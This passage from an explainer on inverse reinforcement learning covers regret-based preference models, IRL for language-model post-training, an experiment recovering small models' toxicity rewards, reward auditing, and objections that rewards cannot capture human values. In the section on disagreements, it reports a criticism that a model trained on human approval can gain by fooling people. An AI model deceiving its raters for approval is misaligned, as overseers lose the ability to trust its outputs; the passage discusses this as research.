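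They also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, which comparisons based on total reward may fail to do. For example, adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect comparisons of total reward between segments of equal length, but it can change whether an agent should finish a task early.

Regret has a disadvantage for transfer, though. Potential shaping changes V and Q by the same amount, so it leaves regret unchanged, and even unlimited comparisons can't rule out a shaped reward. An observer who mistook regret for total reward would infer a reward of zero for each action the optimal owner takes and a negative reward for each of the others. Like the centroid reward described earlier, these rewards lead to the right policy for the original engine, but a machine that used them would keep replacing worn engines even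 if new ones wore out too quickly to be worth installing.

### Inverse reinforcement learning for language models

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as an MDP without a reward. The state is the text so far, an action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the transitions are deterministic and known. Developers have to learn the reward from demonstrations or comparisons.

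The known transitions remove several difficulties that arise with engines, such as the bias in squared TD errors. But text creates a different ambiguity, because each text has only one history and potential shaping can therefore move reward freely between tokens. As with whole days of activities, softmax demonstrations can show how the total rewards of complete responses to the same prompt compare, but not how the reward is divided among the words or how responses to different prompts compare.

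This also limits the practical importance of the dispute over regret. Knox and colleagues show that their regret model and the usual one agree when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end. Two complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions. The models can differ when people judge part of a conversation, since a good reply may make the next one easier.

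Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the next token of a demonstration, is behavioural cloning. Sun and van der Schaar explain that its errors can compound, because one mistake leads to text unlike the demonstrations, where further mistakes are more likely. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the response's length. With an error rate of 0.1% per token on text like the demonstrations, a 100-token response could contain about 10 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

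*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training on whole sequences. It shows that inverse soft Q-learning amounts to ordinary next-token training plus a penalty based on temporal-difference errors, which developers can add to the standard method. Its analysis of the extracted rewards suggests that combining demonstrations with preference data could make rewards more robust.

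### Recovering a model's objective

Researchers can also use a trained model as the demonstrator in IRL. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained each model with a known reward for avoiding toxic language, then tried to recover that reward from its outputs. They looked for a linear function of a model's internal representation that scored the trained model's non-toxic outputs higher than toxic outputs from before the training.

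The inferred rewards classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues then retrained the original models using inferred rewards. The table gives the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
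| Well-recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Poorly recovered reward | 16.5% | 23.6% |

Training with the poorly recovered reward made the smaller model more toxic than it had been before any reward training. This is direct evidence that training on a bad estimate of the reward can be worse than not training on one. The larger model changed little under any reward, so it is a much weaker test of this claim.

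The classification scores are weaker evidence that the method recovered the model's objective. Joselowitz and colleagues chose toxic and non-toxic examples, so they already knew which objective to look for. A reward that separates such sentences may be a good toxicity detector without being what the model learned to maximise. They also found eight rewards for the smaller model that classified about equally well but scored sentences very differently. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. They consider this variety useful because a developer can choose among the rewards. An auditor, however, still has to decide which reward matches the objective the model learned.

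*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes inferring a posterior over rewards. An auditor would measure how widely the plausible rewards differ, check whether the uncertainty estimates are reliable, and test whether the inferred reward is useful for training a policy. The last check can't identify the original model's objective, because many rewards can produce the same policy.

### Disagreements about evidence and values

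Supporters of learning from behaviour argue that people's actions reveal things they would struggle to put into words. A driver who avoids a junction every day gives evidence of a preference without having to explain it. People also bear the consequences of their actions, whereas someone comparing responses can approve a bad one and lose nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly criticise RLHF because a model rewarded for people's approval can gain by fooling them, whereas in an assistance game the reward depends on the person's actual goal. In practice, developers still have to specify a prior over goals and a model of the person, and a mistake in either can make the assistant confidently pursue the wrong goal.

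The case for comparisons and questions is that the demonstrations we need may not exist. Nobody can demonstrate how to run a kind of fleet that hasn't been built, but people may be able to compare two plans for running one. A question can also target the one fact that would change the machine's decision, as in regret-based elicitation. Defenders of behavioural evidence can reply that interpreting comparisons and answers also requires a model of the person, and the dispute over regret shows how much that model can matter. A Bayesian machine can combine actions, comparisons and answers by multiplying their likelihoods, but each likelihood has to be roughly right.

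A more basic objection is that no reward function can represent what people value, because some values concern a pattern of decisions. Suppose the owner runs buses in two districts and thinks it fair to replace worn engines in both or in neither, but unfair to replace them in only one. If a reward that depends only on the current state and action makes both fair policies optimal, then replacing and keeping must be equally good in each district. Replacing engines in only one district is then optimal too, so no such reward can express the owner's view.

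We can fix this example by adding the earlier decisions to the state, as reward machines do, so that the reward can penalise treating districts differently. But the designer has to know that fairness between districts matters to include the right memory, and a larger state means that more of the reward has to be inferred from the data.

Adding memory doesn't help if someone's values don't produce a complete ranking. An owner might compare a plan for safer buses with a plan for more frequent service and find neither better. If the plans were exactly equal, a small saving on the first would make it better. But the owner may still be unable to choose with the saving included. In that case the plans weren't equal, and no pair of numbers can represent the owner's judgement.

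A defender of reward functions could use a set of them and let the machine act only when they all agree. This represents the owner's judgement better, but it conflicts with maximising the average reward, which would choose one of the plans anyway. Asking the owner doesn't necessarily help either, because the owner has no answer to give.

Another reply is that a reward only has to work for a limited task. A navigation system can give useful directions without representing everything a driver cares about. The Minecraft results support this more modest use, but they aren't evidence against the objection about human values, because Laidlaw and colleagues gave each participant a house to build. The goal was already fully specified, and the assistant only had to find out what it was.
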